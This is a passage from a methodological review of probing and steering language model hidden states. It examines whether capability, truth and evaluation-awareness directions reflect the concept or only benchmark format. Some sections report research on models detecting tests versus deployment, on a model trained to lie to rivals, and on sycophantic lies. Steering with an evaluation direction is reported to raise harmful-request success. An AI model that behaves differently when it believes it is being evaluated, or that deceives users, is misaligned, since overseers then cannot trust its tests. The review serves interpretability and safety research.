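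The paper's two other tests don't depend on the regression, but they are weak. Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They read this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. The match rate is nine points above chance, which is more than sampling error would produce over several hundred answers, but science and logic questions would lead to different wording anyway.

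They also steered the model from one reasoning type's average hidden state towards another's, on at most 15 questions that it had got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, so *p* = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With 15 questions, the standard error of the 40.0% is about 13 percentage points, so the test could have detected only a large effect. The steering direction came from the aliased averages, so any improvement could have been due to the style of one benchmark.

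### One probe with two names

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a case in which a researcher can undo the aliasing and see what it hid. The experiments concern truth rather than capabilities. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The prompt also supplies a new code on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that no letter always stands for the same value.

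On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so training a probe to detect the truth produces the same probe as training it to detect the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *x* for truth has an AUROC of 1 − *x* for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every test trial. The truth on rival trials could still be decoded from the final layer's hidden states. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on those states, while a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006.

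The mixed training set works because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can reproduce that pattern, so the probe has to use something else. The mixed set also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of mixing. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely in that variant.

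Aliasing doesn't always produce the wrong answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe from ally trials ranked rival trials by truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. But the usual validation on held-out data doesn't show which probes will work. For one version of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that version with a probe trained on another. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Similarly, a capability probe's success on held-out items from its own benchmarks doesn't show whether it tracks capability or benchmark style.

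### Crossing context with format

A crossed design separates confounded factors by including the combinations that standard datasets leave out. For example, research on evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, needs to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from the difference between average activations in testing and deployment contexts, but test prompts tend to look like benchmark questions and ordinary requests like chat.

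In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) independently varied the purpose of prompts (evaluation or deployment) and their format (benchmark or casual) in tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on evaluation prompts in benchmark format and deployment prompts in casual format, and the paired probe on all four groups. The last two columns show the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

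| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening turns | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe went wrong on both groups in which context and format disagree. These groups are equivalent to the swapped formats in the maths and logic example, and here format affected the probe far more than context did. Tone seems to have mattered little. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the casual requests in formal, academic language without adding benchmark structure, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations.

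Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying context, but it may have learned the source of the prompts instead. Devbunova tested the probe on a held-out fifth of the same data, in which every deployment prompt in either format began as a ShareGPT request and no evaluation prompt did. Context is therefore still confounded with source. The probe may have learned what people tend to ask chatbots about, how DeepSeek-V3 phrases a question, or that MuTual's opening turns are short. An ordinary random split could also put a request in the training set and its rewritten version in the test set. Testing the claim would require at least one new source for each context, with none of its prompts in the training data.

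The labels are also open to dispute. Someone who types a four-option question into a chatbot may well be testing it, so classifying a rewritten request as an evaluation isn't clearly an error. But the opening turn of a MuTual dialogue doesn't test anything without the question that follows. Devbunova describes that group as an approximation.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They first asked each model whether chat transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the best AUROC was 0.622, and several models that had done well on the transcripts fell to chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, dropped from 0.644 to 0.491 because it classified nearly all benchmark-style prompts as evaluations.

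Across about 32 models, scores on the two tasks had a rank correlation of −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.50 to 0.18. Researchers say both tasks measure the same trait, but this interval rules out a strong positive correlation, so the tasks fail Campbell and Fiske's requirement of convergent validity.

Those results concern the models' answers. Nayan and colleagues tested hidden states by applying probes trained on another dataset to the crossed prompts in ten Gemma models. AUROC was 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer, but the average across layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. The higher figures are inflated because the best layer was chosen from several dozen using the test prompts, so they are weak evidence of a signal that persists when the format changes.

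The same paper reports a much stronger result for one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe to separate evaluation from deployment prompts in a set of 400 questions about oversight, then tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, while the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. The researchers take this as evidence of a representation that does not depend on format.

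The rewrites were too mild to show that. One added a request for JSON output to the end of every prompt, and the others added a notice about testing to the beginning. Evaluation and deployment prompts received the same addition, so their original differences in wording remained. An addition that shifts all the scores by the same amount doesn't change AUROC.

The probe used logistic regression, while a simpler probe based on the difference between averages stayed near chance. This contrast doesn't rule out leakage between training and test items, contrary to the paper's claim, because logistic regression can exploit near-duplicates that a difference between averages would miss.

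Nayan and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an evaluation direction at three layers at once. This raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while a random direction lowered it by 2.5. The evaluation direction therefore affects behaviour, but it came from contrasting evaluation prompts with deployment prompts, so the effect could come from either context or format.

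### Seven concepts in three formats

The closest published example of a full crossing deals with relations between words rather than capabilities. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) put seven relations, including antonym, synonym, past tense and plural, into each of three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts, and each prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new word. They studied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in four models.

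They selected attention heads in two ways. To find the heads that drive the answer, they copied each head's average output into prompts with scrambled examples and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Earlier work calls the sum of the top heads' outputs a function vector. They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format, and summed those outputs to get a concept vector. The top five heads from the two methods did not overlap in any of the four models.

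In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for prompts in the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice formats were nearly orthogonal. Judged as tests in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, the vectors would fail badly, because sharing a format made them far more similar than sharing a relation did. Researchers had often treated function vectors as representations of the relation itself.

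Concept vectors grouped by relation instead, though they kept a weaker grouping by format, with an average cosine of 0.55. Some of their advantage arises because the researchers chose the heads for grouping by relation. Steering on separate prompts is a more independent check. With antonym vectors from multiple-choice prompts, the function vector mainly made an opening bracket more likely after "salty", by 53 percentage points, while the concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

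For capabilities, the same layout would need items that call for arithmetic, inference or recall instead of word pairs. It would be more difficult to fill, because a proof or a long calculation is harder to put into different formats than a word pair such as "hot" and "cold".

### Building a dataset that can answer the question

A researcher could begin with a suite that tests several capabilities in a single style. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) has one that avoids the main problem with Sahoo and colleagues' design. Its 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems use the same sets of terms and the same kinds of sentence, such as "All A are B", so reasoning type can vary while vocabulary and sentence form stay almost the same. Half of the inferences of each type are correct. Choo and colleagues' eight classes of user request are another possible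 starting point.

If no such suite exists, a language model can write one. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), the same model generated all the examples for a concept from the same prompt, so that differences in style would not reveal the label. The paper warns that subtler patterns may remain.

A direction found with a single-style suite may still work only in that style, so the researcher should next rewrite the items in several formats. Ideally, every item appears in every format, and all versions of an item go into either the training data or the test data. Where that is impractical, she can assign formats to items at random within each capability, as Jayabahu did with the letter codes. In a large sample, capability and format will then be nearly uncorrelated.

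Rewriting a prompt can change more than its format. Devbunova found that some of DeepSeek-V3's multiple-choice rewrites included answers, for instance in a pre-filled answer field. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations before the clean-up and 94–95% afterwards. The flawed rewrites had therefore reduced the measured effect by between a quarter and two fifths.

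Selection is another risk because DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only the ShareGPT requests it had classified as suitable for a benchmark template. The rewritten group may therefore differ from the original in topic. The rewriting model also introduces its own phrasing. A researcher can reduce this effect of phrasing by having the same model rewrite every group, including items meant to keep their original format.

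The rewritten item must also require the same capability as the original. For example, turning a sum into a multiple-choice question with four options lets the model estimate the answer and rule out the other three, and gives it a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. For each rewrite, researchers should check that the correct answer is unchanged, and have readers who haven't seen the original label the capability the rewrite requires.

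She can then test whether the text alone predicts the labels. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of 15 datasets, without using the meaning of the text. Its AUROC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where invented answers are much longer than accurate ones, but only 0.525 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Within each format, a classifier like this should do little better than chance at predicting the capability. If it scores high, she can identify which features to fix before she looks at any hidden states. A low score is only partly reassuring, because six features cannot capture everything about style.

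Length and difficulty still need to be matched after a careful rewrite. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT requests. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and sampled the same number of requests from each band. This matched the lengths of the two groups used to train the standard probe, but the rewritten requests were still slightly longer and the MuTual turns shorter.

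Matching discards data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength, which removes many of the strongest and weakest people, reduces statistical power and narrows the range of the training data. Sahoo and colleagues' benchmarks would pose the same problem. To lower the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge to its 73.2% on LogiQA, a researcher would have to keep all 16 wrong answers and about 44 right ones, and discard the other 190 items. Raising LogiQA to ARC's 93.6% would mean discarding only 54 items, but all of them would come from the 67 questions the model got wrong. Finding a correctness direction requires plenty of wrong answers, so it would be better to write harder science questions.

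### Holding out whole benchmarks

The final safeguard is to test a probe on benchmarks it was not trained on. This requires at least two benchmarks per capability, because if LogiQA were the only deduction benchmark, leaving it out of training would also leave out deduction.

Scores can be much lower when whole datasets are held out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to detect malicious prompts. Its AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test items from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets excluded from training. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points depending on the dataset, so an average can hide a large drop on one dataset.

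Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found a steeper fall for a more graded property. They trained probes on nine collections of essays by language learners to predict each writer's proficiency. Average agreement with human ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.587 on held-out essays from the same collections. It fell by 35%, to 0.379, when they held out a whole collection. A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length scored just 0.043 lower than the probes.

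The choice of held-out items also matters in a crossed design. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) describes a brain-imaging analysis in which the order of trials was balanced over the whole experiment but not within each training and test set, and the classifier's accuracy fell below chance.

Suppose a researcher crosses arithmetic and logic with three formats and holds out only the multiple-choice arithmetic items. Every multiple-choice item left in the training set is then a logic item, so the probe could learn that answer options indicate logic and misclassify the held-out arithmetic. Holding out all the multiple-choice items together avoids this, because both capabilities then keep the same mix of formats in training.

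The number of benchmarks matters more than the number of items. Suppose each capability has *J* benchmarks with *n* items each, and that styles shift a benchmark's average score with variance *σ*ᵇ² while items vary around that average with variance *σ*ᵉ². The variance of the estimated gap between two capabilities is

2(*σ*ᵇ²/*J* + *σ*ᵉ²/(*Jn*)).

If both variances are 1, a single benchmark of 250 items per capability gives 2.008, and using ten times as many items reduces that only to 2.001. Spreading each capability's 250 items over five benchmarks reduces it to 0.408. The formula assumes that the benchmarks' styles are independent, which is doubtful when benchmarks reuse each other's questions or scoring rules.

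Holding out benchmarks also works only if style is not correlated with capability. If every maths benchmark uses free-form answers and every logic benchmark is multiple-choice, a probe that detects only format will pass the test on each new pair of benchmarks. Holding out benchmarks therefore cannot replace testing each capability in each format.

A failure on a held-out benchmark can be ambiguous too. Five of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's nine collections were each the only one in its language, so holding out one of them changed the language along with the topics and the raters. With a crossed dataset drawn from several sources, a researcher can hold out a format while keeping the sources, then hold out a source while keeping the formats, and see which change lowers the score.

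## Do directions learned from different benchmarks agree?

Two benchmarks for the same capability should yield similar directions. This is the convergent half of Campbell and Fiske's test, and researchers have studied it more than the other half. They have mostly studied directions for correct answers or true statements, and their results conflict. Some teams find a separate direction for almost every dataset, while others find a single direction that works on every dataset they tried.

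### Cosines and transfer

The plain cosine of two directions *u* and *v* is *u·v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. For random directions in *d* dimensions, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B. A cosine of 0.3 is small, but random directions would almost never have one that large. Directions fitted to real hidden states have cosines this large more easily, because hidden states vary in far fewer dimensions.

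Transfer is a more practical measure of agreement. A researcher trains a probe on one benchmark and measures its AUROC on another without retraining. She then compares that score with the AUROC of a native probe, one trained on the second benchmark, because some benchmarks are hard for any probe.

### Seven datasets with mostly separate directions

The best-known negative result comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three small open models answer questions from seven datasets and used another model to judge each answer against the reference. Three datasets cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one has questions about a given passage (SQuAD), one covers biology (BioASQ) and two contain arithmetic word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at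 the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was right.

Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. The cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions directions was above 0.7, but most other cosines were below 0.5. The researchers describe these directions as near-orthogonal, which overstates the separation, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Pairs with higher cosines lost less AUROC in transfer, but the correlation was only 0.59, so the cosine accounted for 35% of the variation in that loss.

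Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, in which a penalty sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the dimensions they used, while the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes shared over 30%. The low overlap adds little evidence for separate directions, because when several dimensions carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps.

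The experiments with mixed training data are stronger evidence that the directions differ. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than its native probe, which was trained on the seventh dataset itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate directions, fitted using the seventh dataset's labels, also did worse than the native probe, so the native direction must lie partly outside the span of the other six. A more complex probe, which routed each hidden state among 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear one trained on the same six datasets.

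When probes fail to transfer, they can endorse far more wrong answers than intended. The team set thresholds meant to keep the probes from endorsing more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar dataset. Ordinary probes endorsed 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious calibration method designed for several tasks cut the average to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

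However, one fixed direction can separate right from wrong answers in all seven datasets. A single probe trained on all of them was only slightly worse on each than the probe trained on that dataset alone, and adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. The researchers take the success of the sum as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But two identical directions add up to the same direction, so overlap need not do any harm, and the result is consistent with either orthogonal or overlapping directions.

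### Fifty models on three benchmarks

Separating right answers from wrong ones on a benchmark may also take more than one direction. The weighted sums of several directions form a subspace, and researchers can compare two subspaces by the angles between them. They pick one unit vector from each subspace, choosing the pair with the smallest angle between them, then repeat with vectors orthogonal to those already chosen. The cosines of these angles are all 1 if the subspaces are identical and all 0 if they are orthogonal. For two single directions, this gives the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

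Subspaces from different models can't be compared directly, because the models' axes do not correspond. One solution is to compare Gram matrices, which list the inner products between all pairs of vectors in a set and stay the same when the axes rotate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, used a similarity measure called the Gram cosine to compare 50 models from six families on three benchmarks (MMLU, MedQA and AGIEval). For each model and benchmark, they extracted the subspace that best separated correct answers.

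On the same benchmark, the subspaces of unrelated models had a similarity of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces from different benchmarks were nearly orthogonal, but partly overlapped when the benchmarks made similar cognitive demands. Kim and Lee conclude that the benchmark, not the model, determines this geometry.

Shared questions could explain part of the agreement. Every model is given the same long or obscure questions, so the subspaces of two models could line up even if neither represents the skill the benchmark targets. A good check would be to fit one model's subspace on half of MMLU and the other model's on the other half. If the similarity then fell sharply, the shared questions would be responsible for the agreement. But even agreement across the two halves would be closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity, because both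 halves come from the same benchmark.

The low similarity between benchmarks is just as ambiguous. MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, MedQA has medical licensing exam questions, and AGIEval has questions from admission and qualification tests. They differ in the knowledge and reasoning they require, and also in source, length and phrasing. Comparing MMLU's medical questions with MedQA would hold the subject roughly constant while changing the source.

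### From trivia to sums

The question-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues agree across more subjects than Azizian's probes do. The direction they learned from TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 on cities, 0.68 to 0.83 on birth years, 0.59 to 0.77 on Olympic medals and 0.78 to 0.86 on bare sums, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. All six datasets consist of open-ended questions, each given after three worked examples, so the probes agree across subjects within one format.

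The wording of the questions does not explain all of this agreement. The team trained a comparison classifier on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the question alone. This classifier beat the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six language models, but did worse on cities and birth years for all six, so the hidden states contain something useful that the text embeddings lack. On sums, the paper's text reports that the direction leads by 28 to 39 points, but the paper's results range from 35 points ahead of the best alternative to 8 points behind. For Llama 3.3 70B, asking the model how confident it was worked better than the direction (0.913 against 0.835).

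The AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance however many trivia questions the researchers used. Directions trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia direction, so there is a weak signal that the trivia direction does not detect.

The choice of layer accounts for some of the gap. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers used layer 76 of 80 because it was best for TriviaQA. Using layer 32 instead raised the trivia direction's AUROC from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K and from 0.835 to 0.979 on sums. The layer 32 figures are somewhat too high because the researchers picked that layer by its results on the same datasets.

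Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction tracks confidence, which would explain why it transfers between subjects that have little in common. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" lay at its low end, and among questions about birth years, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein lay near the top. Agreement across subjects therefore doesn't establish that the direction represents knowledge or arithmetic.

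### An ARC direction on other multiple-choice tests

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a direction to choose answers. They put each candidate answer after its question and recorded the model's hidden state at the last token. The direction was the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 science questions from ARC-Challenge. On new questions, they chose the candidate whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction. For comparison, they also chose the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

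In three models, the ARC direction beat this baseline by 5 to 20 percentage points on MMLU's biology questions and by 7 to 22 points on world history. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible ending for a short passage, it scored 11 to 27 points below the baseline. The researchers conclude that models represent factual correctness and commonsense coherence in separate subspaces.

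HellaSwag is a hard test of that idea because the baseline, the model's probability for a text, already measures how plausible the text is. Even directions built from HellaSwag's own questions lost to the baseline in two of the three models, by 5 and 16 points. The ARC direction scored 10 to 17 points lower than those directions, a clear loss but a smaller one than the headline figure.

Across five models, no two directions learned from ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions) had a cosine above 0.31. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all three cosines were below 0.16 in absolute value. Yet in that model the ARC direction gained 20 points on biology, while the direction learned from MMLU biology gained nothing. If the ARC direction works on biology, its low cosine with the biology direction cannot mean that the two benchmarks involve unrelated kinds of correctness.

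Noise probably contributes to the low cosines. Armstrong and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio *R*, the length of the average difference vector divided by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. In those units, the squared length of the vector is *R*². Random error accounts for about *d*/*N* of it, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *N* is the number of questions. Two estimates of the same direction from separate sets of questions should therefore have a cosine of roughly

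1 − *d* / (*N R*²).

For Llama 3.2 1B, with *d* = 2,048, *N* = 50 and *R* = 8.1, this gives a ceiling of 0.38. Across the five models, the ceiling ranges from 0.35 to 0.68. The true ceilings may be higher, because doubling the number of questions reduced *R* by less than this formula implies. But MMLU's validation sets have only 10 to 30 questions per subject, so the MMLU direction is probably noisier than the ARC direction. A cosine of 0.31 might be about half of what perfect agreement would produce.

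The ARC direction did not help with free-form answers. For each TriviaQA question, a model wrote five answers and the researchers used the direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for choosing a correct answer whenever there was one. The researchers blame the change of format, since the ARC answers were short phrases and the generated ones were sentences of varying length. That is plausible, but the task was also harder because the wrong options were now the model's own mistakes instead of an examiner's.

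### When training on several datasets helps

Azizian's mixtures failed on new datasets, but *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports mixtures that succeeded. The team gave models questions with ready-made right and wrong answers and trained probes to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify). When the team trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models. In Qwen2-7B, for example, it rose from 0.66 to 0.91.

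Three older GPT-2 models gained at most five points. They are smaller than the other models and were not instruction-tuned, and either difference could explain the small gains. Gains also varied by dataset. The reported averages imply that performance on FEVER improved by about 15 points in Qwen2-7B but got slightly worse in Llama 3.2 3B.

Before training their probes, Cho and colleagues reduced each hidden state to the five dimensions most closely related to the labels. For Qwen2-7B, this alone raised the AUROC of a probe trained on TruthfulQA from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. Some probes may therefore transfer poorly because they fit quirks of their training set across thousands of dimensions. Azizian's ordinary probes could use all 3,584 dimensions.

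Results on a fifth dataset, HaluEval, were very different. In the six models with full results, the TruthfulQA probe's AUROC on HaluEval was 0.18 to 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.98 or more. The team found an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08 between the two directions, described them as essentially orthogonal and left HaluEval out of the averages. But an unrelated direction should score about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the probe ranks most pairs of answers in the wrong order, which the plain cosine does not show.

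The length of HaluEval's invented answers is a likely cause. Results from the smallest GPT-2 model support this explanation, since its native probes reached 0.98 on HaluEval but only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. When probes barely separate correct from incorrect answers on ordinary questions, a near-perfect score on HaluEval is unlikely to reflect how well the model represents truth.

Cho and colleagues also steered Qwen2-7B with the TruthfulQA direction. Without steering, the model's error rate on held-out TruthfulQA questions was 56%. Steering raised it to 61% with one sign of the direction and lowered it to 52% with the other. They did not test whether the direction changes behaviour on other datasets.

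### General and specific directions in the same model

Ying and colleagues argue that disagreement between two probes is weak evidence against a shared direction. Suppose dimensions 1 and 2 both reveal whether a statement is true in one dataset, and dimensions 2 and 3 do so in another. If the first probe relied on dimension 1 and the second on dimension 3, their cosine similarity would be 0 and neither would transfer to the other dataset, even though dimension 2 works for both. Researchers would find dimension 2 only if they trained a probe on both datasets together.

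The team tested this idea on five types of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), two sets of lies and three existing honesty tests. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among the five types. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But probes trained on the five types were close to chance on the two sets of lies.

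One set of lies consists of sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. In the other, the model is told to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A probe trained on this second set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, because its labels reverse the usual relation between truth and honesty. Flipping the probe's sign gives an AUROC of about 0.72 for detecting literal truth, so the probe found some of the same signal.

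A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist, but the labels make the word "truth" questionable. The label "honest" goes with true sentences for ordinary statements and with false ones in the role-play set. In both cases, the model says the kind of thing the user asked for.

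The covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC between datasets, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. For most pairs, the plain cosine was near zero whether or not the probes transferred, so low plain cosines like those of Azizian and Armstrong are not enough to show that two directions have nothing in common.

Most of that 98% follows from algebra. Let *S* be the covariance of the test dataset and *δ* the difference between its two class averages. The direction that best separates the averages relative to the spread of the scores is *v* = *S*⁻¹*δ*. Putting this into the formula for the weighted cosine between a borrowed probe *u* and the native probe *v* gives

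*u*ᵀ*Sv* / √((*u*ᵀ*Su*)(*v*ᵀ*Sv*)) = [*u·δ* / √(*u*ᵀ*Su*)] / √(*δ*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*δ*).

The weighted cosine is the borrowed probe's separation as a fraction of the native probe's. A probe's separation is the gap between its average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores.

If the native AUROC is 0.99, the classes are equally large and the scores are normally distributed, then transfer AUROC rises in almost a straight line with the weighted cosine, from 0.50 at a cosine of 0 to 0.62 at 0.25, 0.75 at 0.5, 0.88 at 0.75 and 0.99 at 1. Ying and colleagues got a similar fit (R² of 0.957 to 0.999) from artificial data, with no language model. The weighted cosine is the better measure of agreement, but it gives no more evidence than transfer does about what two probes have in common. Two probes that both detected answer length would fit the line equally well.

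#### Separating the directions

To isolate the two kinds of direction, the team trained a probe on all the datasets, then subtracted each hidden state's component along the probe's direction, so that *h* became *h* − (*h·v*)*v*, where *v* is a unit vector in that direction. They then trained a new probe on the result, which had to find a direction perpendicular to the first, and repeated the process. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on one of the honesty tests, and the next few also worked on every dataset.

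After removing these general directions and some shared by smaller groups of datasets, they repeated the procedure on each dataset separately. The new directions classified their own dataset well but were mostly near chance on the others. This failure to transfer was largely guaranteed, because the procedure had already removed what the datasets share. The more informative result is that each dataset still contained a signal that separates true statements from false ones. That signal could reflect a particular type of truth or just the style in which one dataset expresses falsehood.

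The team also erased all the linear information about one type of truth and trained new probes. These were still near-perfect on their own datasets, but transfer failed between some pairs of datasets and still worked between others. When the team fitted a simple model of shared dimensions to these results, it assigned most of the signal to directions shared by three to six datasets.

The general direction was less useful for steering than the specific ones. On 1,024 factual questions, the researchers measured the difference between the log-probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the correct answer and to a wrong answer of the same type. Steering with the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. Steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about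 7%.

These effects were small, and largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. The comparison also gives the specific directions an advantage, because many of them came from datasets of facts, while the general direction mixed facts with sycophancy. The specific direction for sycophancy did more damage than the general one. The match between a direction's training data and the test may have mattered more than whether the direction was general or specific.

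Agreement can also change with training. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59. A low cosine between directions learned from two benchmarks may therefore be due to the version of the model tested rather than the benchmarks.

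### Why the mixtures gave different answers

The three studies that trained on mixtures differ in ways that explain much of their disagreement.

| Study | Datasets | What the label means | Where the mixture was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | General knowledge, reading, biology and arithmetic | The model's own answer is right or wrong | On a dataset left out of training | Much worse than native probes |
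| Cho and colleagues | Misconceptions, science, common sense and claims | A supplied answer is right or wrong | On a dataset left out of training | Average AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models |
| Ying and colleagues | Five types of statement, two sets of lies and three honesty tests | A statement is true, or the model is honest | On new examples from the training datasets | About as good as the best individual probes |

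A probe trained on several datasets can succeed on new examples from them even if the datasets share no representation of truth. Suppose truth shows up only in dimension 1 for one dataset and only in dimension 2 for another. The direction (1, 1) then works on both, with some added noise, and a probe trained on both will find something like it. That probe will fail on a third dataset where truth shows up only in dimension 3. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones.

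Azizian's team got a similar result from the same kind of test when they trained on all seven datasets, so the two papers' results agree where their tests match. Only testing on a dataset left out of training can distinguish a shared direction from a sum of separate ones, and Azizian's probes failed that test. For the five types of statement, Ying's ordinary transfer results are better evidence than the joint probe, because each of those probes was trained on only one type.

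That leaves the contrast between Azizian and Cho, who both held out whole datasets. Cho's four datasets are more alike, since none requires a calculation, and training on SciQ may well help with CommonsenseQA when both supply the wrong answers. The labels differ too. The model may assign a low probability to a supplied wrong answer, so a probe can succeed by detecting that low probability. When the model writes its own wrong answer, it has usually assigned that answer a fairly high probability, and the probe has to detect an error that the model itself made. Nobody has yet trained both kinds of probe on the same questions, which would show how much the labels matter.

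### How far this evidence reaches capabilities

Arithmetic and trivia datasets are meant to measure different things, so a low cosine between their directions is not a failure of convergent validity. The directions should differ if correctness in arithmetic and correctness in recall depend on different processes. Testing convergent validity requires directions for the same capability in different formats, and few of these comparisons use them.

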